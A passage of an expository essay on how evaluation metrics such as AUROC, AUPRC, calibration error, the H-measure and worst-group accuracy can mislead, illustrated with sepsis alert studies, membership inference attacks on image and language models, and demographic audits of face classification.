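| Under 34 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 0.75 | 67% | 32.2% | 14% |
| All | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

The AUROC is 0.86 for all patients but much lower for those over 69, who account for more than half of the sepsis cases. About 40% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC compare a septic patient over 69 with a younger patient without sepsis. Older patients tend to have higher scores, so the model ranks many of these pairs correctly without distinguishing older patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

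Sepsis is ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but precision is lower in the oldest group. The threshold flags almost a third of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than one in a hundred of the younger ones. Patients over 69 account for a quarter of the stays and about 60% of the false alerts. The model misses two thirds of the septic patients under 34. A separate threshold for each group could shift the balance between false alerts and missed cases, but it would not change the AUROC of 0.75.

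Figures for small groups need more caution. Only one of Mass General Brigham's 1,397 obstetric admissions in the study period met the main definition of sepsis. The AUROC for this group is 0.80 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.81). With a single positive, AUROC is the share of other patients who scored lower. The interval is narrow because there are many other patients, and it can't be used to predict how the model would rank the next septic mother.

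### AUPRC as a remedy

Many researchers recommend the AUPRC for rare conditions because precision matters so much and AUROC doesn't measure it. One common way to calculate the AUPRC is to average the precision at each real positive's position in the ranking. The first section described two models that both had an AUROC of 0.8 on three positives and five negatives. One ranked the positives first, third and fifth, which gives precisions of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5 and an AUPRC of 0.76. The other ranked them first, second and sixth, which gives precisions of 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6 and an AUPRC of 0.83.

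Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for looking at precision in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. At a threshold that finds half the positives, false alarms rise from 160 to 1,600, so precision falls from about 76% to 24%, while the ROC curve stays the same. They also simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8, though one was much better at the top of the ranking. This difference was visible near the start of the ROC curves and in the precision curves, and the better classifier had the higher AUPRC.

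They then tested five tools that search for genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. Their second data set had 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder's AUPRC was about twice RNAmicro's (0.106 against 0.054). A laboratory that can check only the top candidates would do better with MiRFinder.

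AUPRC scores are hard to compare across test sets with different prevalence. A model that guesses at random flags the same mix of cases as the whole population, so its precision at every threshold and its expected AUPRC both equal the prevalence. Its expected AUROC is 0.5 on any data set. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) gives the example of a common image test in which 90% of the cases count as positive, so random guesses get an AUPRC of about 0.90.

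Dutta and colleagues' results show how this complicates comparisons. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, a research definition on which they had trained the model; SEP-1, the basis for quality reports from US hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses to track the disease.

| Definition | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by prevalence |
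| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 8 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 13 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 6 |

The model does best on SEP-1 by AUROC and best on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. Much of Sepsis-3's advantage comes from its higher prevalence, and dividing each AUPRC by the prevalence restores the AUROC order. *CODE-II* (2025), a data set of heart recordings, recommends comparing AUPRC with chance in this way. An AUPRC of 0.60 is 12 times better than chance at a prevalence of 5%, but only 1.2 times better at 50%. The ratio is also flawed because it cannot exceed one divided by the prevalence, so at 50% even a perfect model is only twice as good as chance.

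### The reply: what each area rewards

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rare positives alone are no reason to prefer AUPRC. They write both measures as averages over thresholds $t$, with one threshold at the score of each real positive. If $p$ is the prevalence and $F(t)$ is the share of all cases that score above $t$,

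$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \text{mean}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p) \times \text{mean}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Apart from the prevalence, which is the same for every model on a given test set, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in dividing by $F(t)$. Near the top of the ranking, few cases score above the threshold, so $F(t)$ is small and a false positive lowers AUPRC a lot. A false positive further down lowers it only a little. AUROC gives every false positive the same weight.

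Suppose a ward has ten patients, and the two who will develop sepsis are second and eighth in the model's ranking. One improved model moves the second-ranked patient up to first, and another moves the eighth-ranked patient up to seventh.

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ranking | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| Septic patients first and eighth | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Septic patients second and seventh | 0.625 | 0.393 |

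Both changes fix one wrongly ordered pair, so they raise AUROC by the same amount, but the change at the top raises AUPRC about 14 times as much. That change is the valuable one if the ward can examine only one patient. If the ward must find both septic patients, only the other change helps, by cutting the number of examinations from eight to seven. Which change is better depends on how the ward will use the ranking, and that would still be true if half the patients had sepsis.

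McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the highest-ranked predictions matter, as in choosing molecules for drug experiments. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening where missing a case is worse than a false alarm. Judging MiRFinder by AUPRC, where it does better, fits their advice because laboratory checks of candidate genes are expensive.

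They also searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a method for classifying rare cases, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim. Saito and Rehmsmeier did use the area under the curve to compare tools, but they mainly recommended looking at the whole precision-recall curve.

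The two sides are partly answering different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier worry that a reader will see a high AUROC and expect reliable alerts. MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92 could mislead someone this way, since four out of five alerts there are false. McDermott and colleagues answer that when comparing models, it doesn't matter how high the scores are, as long as the better model scores higher. The comparison of Epic's two versions supports them, because AUROC ranked the versions correctly at every site.

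AUROC's equal weighting is also a choice. It gives full weight to thresholds that would flag half of a ward's well patients, which no hospital would use. This problem is worse in tasks where only very low false positive rates are useful. Sepsis alerts are hard to place in McDermott and colleagues' scheme because a missed case can be fatal, but staff who get many false alerts may start to ignore them. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a competition for detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, concludes that neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows the burden of false alarms. For a hospital, the number of alerts and their precision at a chosen true positive rate are more useful than either.

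McDermott and colleagues' last objection to AUPRC is that choosing models by it favours improvements for groups with higher prevalence. Patients in these groups tend to have higher scores, so they make up most of the top of the ranking. In a simulation with two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly made random changes to a ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group.

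The effect was weaker on four real data sets, where prevalence differed less between groups, and the results were mixed where the gap was smallest. At Tufts, prevalence is ten times as high in the oldest patients as in the youngest, a larger gap than in the simulation. A hospital that selected a sepsis model by AUPRC could therefore choose one that does little for its younger patients.

### What the score means

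AUPRC, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether the scores are accurate probabilities. In a calibrated model, 10% of patients with a score of 10 develop sepsis.

The Epic scores are not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. The meaning of a score also varies between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory.

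Calibration matters when a hospital chooses its threshold. Suppose the staff think that missing a septic patient is 19 times as bad as examining a well patient unnecessarily. An alert is then worthwhile if the risk is at least 5%, because 0.05 × 19 equals 0.95 × 1. With a calibrated model, the threshold would be a score of 5, but with this model the hospital first has to find out from its own records which score corresponds to a 5% risk.

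Without such a calculation, evaluators often use the threshold that best balances the true and false positive rates, which ignores prevalence and the consequences of each mistake. At Mass General Brigham, that threshold was 9. It caught 82% of septic patients but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Calibration error, a common summary of calibration, groups patients by score and averages the gap between predicted and actual risk. Dutta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for the Adult Sepsis Event and 0.07 for SEP-1. Sepsis is so rare that a model giving everyone a risk of zero would have a lower error on Sepsis-3, at 0.029, which is the prevalence.

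The order of the three errors is probably weak evidence about the definitions. If the scores are too high throughout, the error is the average score minus the prevalence. An average score of about 8% would match all three figures, since 8 − 2.9, 8 − 2.0 and 8 − 1.2 are roughly 5, 6 and 7 percentage points. The scores would then look best calibrated against Sepsis-3 only because it counts the most patients as septic.

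A well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish patients who have sepsis from those who don't. A model that gave every patient at Mass General Brigham a risk of 2.9% would have a calibration error of zero on Sepsis-3 and an AUROC of 0.5. A hospital can correct a badly calibrated score by adjusting it to match the rates in its own records. If the correction keeps the order of the scores, AUROC and AUPRC stay the same, so they can't be used to tell whether the scores have been corrected.

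## Detecting which data a model was trained on

Sepsis is rare, which explains much of the gap between a high AUROC and a useful alert. AUROC can also mislead researchers who measure privacy, even though they usually test on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

In membership inference, an attacker who has a trained model and a record, such as a patient's file, tries to decide whether the record was in the training data. If a clinic trained the model on its HIV patients, a correct "yes" reveals a diagnosis. The better such attacks work, the more the model leaks about its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test as a game in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker sees a training record or a new one from the same source. Its main example is an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10,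 a standard collection, with another 25,000 kept as non-members.

Earlier researchers mostly scored attacks by AUROC or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the specificity:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

On a half-and-half test set this equals ordinary accuracy, and guessing scores 50%.

### Right on average, never sure

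The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is low when the model is confident of the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so the attacker labels an image a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But even among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, only 48% were members, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attack found no members. It is good at ruling images out, since all of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members.

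Inferring that someone is not in the training data can also harm them, for example if the data list people who passed a security check. Usually, though, the sensitive fact is that someone is in the data.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an average is the wrong way to measure privacy. One attack might identify a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guess about the rest, while another is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can expose anyone. The paper puts the AUROC of an attack that recognises 0.1% of members at about 51%, but the correct figure is 50.05%, which strengthens the argument because it is even closer to chance.

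They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible. They prefer this to precision because precision depends on the fraction of tested examples that were in the training data, which an attacker often doesn't know.

### How the order of the attacks changed

The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) accounts for how hard each record is. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, half with the record and half without. The attacker then converts each model's confidence in the right answer to log odds and fits a bell curve to each group. The score is the likelihood of the target model's confidence under the "with" curve divided by its likelihood under the "without" curve.

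Suppose models label a clear photo of a horse correctly with 99% confidence whether or not they trained on it. For a mislabelled photo, they give the wrong label 10% confidence if they didn't train on it and 90% if they did. A target model that gives the wrong label 85% confidence almost certainly trained on that photo. An attacker who only compares losses would judge the horse photo more likely to be training data, because its loss is lower.

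Carlini and colleagues also ran earlier attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table identifies those attacks by their first authors.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shokri | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Song | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Yeom (the loss threshold) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Jayaraman | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Watson | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| Sablayrolles | 56.3% | 1.7% |
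| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Of the seven earlier attacks, the three with the lowest balanced accuracy find the most members at a 0.1% false positive rate. Among these three, the lower the balanced accuracy, the more members the attack finds. All three adjust for the difficulty of each record. Long's attack targets only the 10% of images that least resemble the others and makes no confident guess about the rest, so its balanced accuracy can't be high.

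On a set of Wikipedia sentences, the LiRA attack had a balanced accuracy of 65.6%, just below the 65.7% of Sablayrolles's attack. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the sentences used in training, while Sablayrolles's attack found 1.0%.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack wrongly flags 25 of 25,000 non-members as members. LiRA correctly flags about 2,100 members at that rate, so about 99% of the records it flags are members. If only one in every 100 candidate records were a member, that share would fall to 46%.

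The choice of measure also affects which models look private. Across the three image collections in the study, AUROC was higher for models with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. At low false positive rates, however, CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than models trained on the larger ImageNet collection, even though the CIFAR-10 models had a much smaller gap. Among CIFAR-10 models with the same gap, some were 100 times as vulnerable as others. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success, and proposes it as a warning sign that takes little compute.

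Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. Carlini and colleagues also report results at 0.001%, which is one false positive per 100,000 non-members. Even across their ten repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, that rate amounts to two or three falsely flagged images.

### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.55

Suppose Detector A identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everything else. At any false positive rate (FPR), it finds that 10% plus a fraction FPR of the other 90%, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.1 + 0.9 × FPR. The area under this line is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. Detector B is slightly better than chance throughout, with TPR = FPR^0.818. The area under its curve is 1/1.818, which is also 0.55.

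| False positive rate | Members found by A | Members found by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| 27% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| 80% | 82.0% | 83.3% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Detector A finds 29 times as many training-set members as Detector B. The ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 27%, and beyond that B's true positive rate is higher by a percentage point or two.

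AUROC weights all false positive rates equally, and the range from 0 to 0.1% is a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so A's large lead in true positive rate there adds only 0.0001 to its area. B makes up the difference with a tiny lead over nearly three quarters of the axis. About 70% of each detector's area comes from false positive rates above 50%, where an attacker would wrongly flag more than half of the records that were not in the training data.

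Balanced accuracy does little better. With the best threshold for each, it is 55% for A and 53.7% for B.

### Hand's objection to AUROC

The statistician David Hand had already attacked AUROC on more general grounds. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, starts from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $c$ be the cost of missing a positive and $1-c$ the cost of a false positive, so that $c = 0.5$ makes them equally serious. With prevalence $p$, the average loss per case is

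$$\text{Loss} = c \, p \, (1 - \text{TPR}) + (1-c)(1-p) \, \text{FPR}$$

For each value of $c$, some threshold minimizes this loss. An evaluator who doesn't know $c$ can average the minimum loss over a range of plausible values. Hand shows that, for a smooth, concave ROC curve, one such average equals $2p(1-p)(1-\text{AUROC})$, so ranking classifiers by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this average loss.

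The problem is that the weights on $c$ depend on the classifier's scores. Each score is the best threshold for one particular $c$, and the average weights each $c$ by the number of cases with the matching score. Two classifiers with different scores therefore get different weights, as if false positives were more serious for one than for the other. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and calling the one with the larger number taller.

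In the example, Detector A gives 95% of the records the same score, which corresponds to $c = 0.53$. Nearly all the weight in its AUROC is therefore on the case where missing a member is slightly worse than a false accusation. Detector B's weight is spread over values of $c$ from 0 to 0.55, though 86% of it is above 0.45. Neither weighting suits an attacker who needs to be sure that a flagged record is a member. If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a miss, A cuts the loss by 10% compared with flagging no records, and B cuts it by practically nothing.

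Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default they follow the curve $6c(1-c)$, which is highest at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. H is one minus the ratio of the classifier's average loss to that of a useless classifier, so a useless classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On a half-and-half test set, Detector A has an H of about 0.053 and Detector B about 0.012, although their AUROCs are equal. The default weights favour nearly equal costs, and Hand advises evaluators who know more about the costs to use their own weights and report the default H as well.

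He also gives a real example in which two simple models predict which bank customers will be good ones. One model had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) and the other had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). The data set was small and both models were poor, so the example shows that the two metrics can rank models differently, but not how often they do.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Suppose instead that a user takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, whatever the costs, and that all costs are equally likely. If both classes also count equally, the expected loss is

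$$\frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

The weights on the costs are now the same for every classifier. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because many randomly chosen thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues add that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that its default weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in a paper on when AUROC is a suitable way to judge classifiers, reply that its inconsistency does not depend on costs. It also appears when an evaluator averages plain accuracy over thresholds taken from each classifier's own scores. They accept that AUROC is consistent for screening, such as when a fraud team can check only a fixed share of transactions. But the evaluator must then treat every share as equally likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate.

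AUROC is not a suitable measure of privacy, even though Flach and colleagues defend it well as a consistent measure. An attacker who wants to identify a few training examples with confidence would not choose a threshold at random.

### Partial AUROC

Evaluators can also measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve with usable false positive rates. *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (McClish, 1989) shows how to estimate the area over a chosen range of false positive rates and the uncertainty of that estimate. Dividing this partial area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate within it. For false positive rates from 0 to 0.1%, the average is 10.0% for Detector A and 0.19% for Detector B. From 0 to 10%, the averages are 14.5% and 8.4%, so the wider range hides most of the difference between the detectors.

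The evaluator therefore has to justify the range. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that the result can depend strongly on the range, and that a comparison of partial areas may lack the statistical power to detect real differences. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* recounts McClish's example, which compared readings of CT scans with and without the patient's history. The readings differed significantly at a false positive rate of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

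### Attacks on language models

Recent studies of language models usually report AUROC and the true positive rate at one or more low false positive rates. The true positive rate often differs much more between attacks than AUROC does. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller, specialised data set. Averaged over 11 data sets, their attack had an AUROC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the strongest earlier one. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 14.6% of members against 5.2%, or 2.8 times as many.

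Earlier attacks compared the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word) before and after fine-tuning, so a few tokens with extreme changes could dominate the average. Chen and colleagues instead slide short windows along the text and count each window as one vote on whether the text was in the training data. As with Percent Better in the forecasting studies, the size of the differences doesn't affect the votes, so one extreme token cannot decide the result.

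*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports a similar contrast for another attack on fine-tuned models. The attack's AUROC was 91.0% on the small model Qwen-3-0.6B, 7.3 points above the strongest earlier attack, but at a false positive rate of about 0.1% it found 10 to 15 times as many members as the next best attack.

Researchers have not settled on one false positive rate. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) uses 1%, and finds that the better way to combine token scores into a score for the text depends on whether the goal is a high true positive rate at low false positive rates. *EL-MIA* (2025), which tests whether attackers can detect sensitive details such as names in the training data, uses 5%. Its best attack in one comparison had an AUROC of 0.616 and found 10% of members, twice what guessing would find. Carlini and colleagues had called rates between 3% and 40% too high to be meaningful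 in practice. At 5%, Detector A leads Detector B by only 14.5% to 8.6%.

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) studies attacks that use only a model's output text, not its probabilities, and reports AUROC, balanced accuracy and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. On one set of mathematics problems, an attack that used the probabilities correctly identified at least 15 times as many training examples at that false positive rate as earlier text-only attacks did. The paper's own text-only attack closed that gap.

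The largest of these studies relies mainly on AUROC. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA at a realistic scale. With typical training, AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 across model sizes, and they conclude that the attack's success is limited. Training one model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised its AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744.

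They chose AUROC because true positive rates over a wide range of false positive rates are harder to show in one plot, but they also publish the ROC curves on logarithmic axes and a chart of true positive rates at fixed low false positive rates. Those are the results to check before calling a model safe, because in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, versions of LiRA with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.72 differed by orders of magnitude in how many training examples they identified at low false positive rates.

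## Face classification across groups of people

An average over people can hide a group for whom a classifier works badly, just as an average over false positive rates can hide the few rates that matter to an attacker. In 2017 several companies sold software that classifies the person in a photo as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

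Buolamwini and Gebru first examined the people in two existing face benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for guessing gender and age. Only 22 of IJB-A's 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. They then built a more balanced test set from official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women, in countries where most people have dark skin or most have light skin. A dermatologist gave each person one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III count as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

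| Group | Share of the test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker women | 21.3% | 79.2% | 65.5% | 65.3% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% | 88.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | 93.7% | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The paper calls these figures positive predictive values, the medical term for precision, but they are the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly. Microsoft's figures are 89.3% for the 567 women and 97.4% for the 703 men, so its classifier labelled about 506 women and 18 men "female". That label's precision is therefore 506/524, or 96.5%, which the paper lists as the true positive rate. The 94.0% for Face++ on lighter women also looks like an error, because the other Face++ figures imply 90 to 91%.

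### How the mix of people decides the ranking

Overall accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the test set, just as it weights ill and healthy patients by prevalence. With $w_g$ for the share of group $g$ and $A_g$ for the accuracy on it,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \sum_g w_g \times A_g$$

Microsoft's classifier correctly classified about 215 of 271 darker-skinned women, 299 of 318 darker-skinned men, 291 of 296 lighter-skinned women and all 385 lighter-skinned men. Its overall accuracy was 93.7% (1,190 of 1,270).

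With IJB-A's mix of people, 59.4% of whom are lighter-skinned men, the same group accuracies would give Microsoft an overall accuracy of 97.8% and IBM 94.9%. IBM's score would rise by seven percentage points without any change to its software. Real scores on IJB-A could differ because its photos vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do.

The mix can also change the winner. Face++ is better than Microsoft on men, at 99.3% against 97.4%, and worse on women, at 78.7% against 89.3%. If $w$ is the share of women in the test set, the two tie when Microsoft's lead on women balances its deficit on men:

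$$10.6\,w = 1.9\,(1 - w), \qquad w = \frac{1.9}{12.5} = 15.2\%$$

If the mix of skin types within each sex stays fixed, Microsoft is more accurate than Face++ only on test sets with more women than that. On a set that is 90% men, Face++ would have an accuracy of 97.2%, against 96.6% for Microsoft. The benchmarks people used weren't far from this. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard test for face recognition, is an estimated 77.5% male, and at that mix Microsoft's lead would shrink from 3.7 points to 0.9.

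Which classifier ranks second depends on the share of darker faces in the benchmark. IBM is more accurate than Face++ on lighter faces (96.8% against 95.3%) but less accurate on darker ones (77.6% against 83.5%), so they tie overall when 1.5/(1.5 + 5.9), or 20%, of the faces are darker. Face++ ranks second on the parliamentary set, where 46% of the faces are darker. IBM would rank second at Adience's share of 14%. However, IBM's lead on lighter faces amounts to about ten people out of 681, so it could be due to chance.

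No such reversal is possible between Microsoft and IBM, because Microsoft is better in all four groups. Readers need the group figures, not just the overall figure, to check this or to recompute the average for a different population.

### What the companies changed

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on darker-skinned women and by 5.72 to 8.3 points overall. Microsoft's overall error rate had been 6.3%, so its new rate was below 0.6%.

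The second audit added Amazon and the face recognition company Kairos. Their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%, but their error rates on darker women were 31.37% and 22.50%. If the test set kept its original share of each group, both companies would have an error rate of about 2.5% on everyone else, and darker women would account for about three quarters of their errors.

This suggests that naming companies in the published results pushed them to improve, though the comparison is not controlled because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017. The parliamentary photos were also public by 2018, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other photos.

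### Official tests of face recognition

Face recognition software has to find or confirm a particular person, which is harder than guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that judge whether two photos show the same person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with results updated in March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people match overall, then compares false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. As with the older patients in the sepsis study, a single threshold produces more false positives in a group whose scores run higher, which can happen here when the training data contain few faces from that group.

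UK police run roughly 25,000 searches a month that compare a photo of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, with photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos. The database had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men.

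The false positive rate here is the share of searches for someone who isn't in the database that return at least one person above the threshold. The true positive rate is the share of searches for someone who is in the database that return the right person.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
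| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software makes no false matches but misses more people than at lower thresholds. It finds 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Lower thresholds nearly remove this difference but create a much larger one in false positives.

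According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The live system's rates may also be higher than the table's at the same threshold, because a bigger database creates more chances of a false match. In a test of another product, Corsight's Apollo 4, the false positive rate was one in 57,000 with a list of 1,800 people and one in 5,700 with a list of 18,000.

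The overall rate again depends on the mix of people searched. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 for different mixes. If the six combinations of ethnicity and sex are equally common, 34% of searches for people outside the database return a candidate. The figure is 15% with the census mix and 13% with the mix of people police arrest. Black women make up 37% of the top false candidates when the six groups are equally common and 9% with the arrest mix.

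The Home Office relies on trained staff to check every candidate, and has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) ran Idemia's algorithm on the same photos. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on the algorithm's scale, it found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned no false positives in any group. The groups differed only outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, for example, the false positive rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41.

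The volunteers' photos were mostly sharp and well framed, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of accuracy on harder photos. In a laboratory test reported in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Apollo 4 found 89% of the people it was looking for. When Cambridge University researchers tested the system with actors at the same threshold of 55, it identified 50.7%.

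Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a Guardian story about a police inspectorate report from November 2026. The inspectors found that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators acted on matches without making enough further enquiries.

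### Worst-group accuracy and other summaries

Evaluators can report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group, if they don't want the result to depend on the mix of groups in the test set. In *Gender Shades*, worst-group accuracy is 79.2% for Microsoft, 65.5% for Face++ and 65.3% for IBM. Adding more lighter-skinned men to the test set wouldn't change these figures.

Worst-group accuracy depends only on the group where a classifier does worst. Face++ and IBM have nearly the same worst-group accuracy, although Face++ classifies about 36 more of the 318 darker men correctly. The measure also ranks a classifier that is right 80% of the time in every group above one that is right 79% of the time in one group and 99% in the others, though few people would choose the first. The usual solution is to report worst-group accuracy beside overall accuracy, or to set a minimum accuracy that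 every group must reach and rank the models that meet it by their average.

NIST publishes several summaries that use more of the groups, including the ratio of the highest false positive rate to the lowest and the ratio of the highest to the mean. These summaries can give opposite impressions of the same system. The table applies them to the white, Asian and Black rates for Cognitec's software, using a plain mean of the three rates.

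| Threshold | Highest minus lowest | Highest divided by lowest | Highest divided by mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 5.5 points | about 140 | 1.7 |
| 0.75 | 21.3 points | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 39.4 points | 4.4 | 1.4 |

The software is fairest at 0.8 by the difference and at 0.7 by the ratio of highest to lowest. The difference is closer to what matters to the people affected, since it measures how many more of them get a false match. The ratio of 140 is also fragile. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, as it would if only one person were affected. One more false match could have halved the ratio, and one fewer would have made it infinite.

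### Small groups

Splitting a test set leaves fewer people in each group. For darker women in the parliamentary set, Microsoft's accuracy of 79.2% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the 21-point gap with lighter men. But chance could explain Microsoft's lead over Face++ on lighter men, which is three people.

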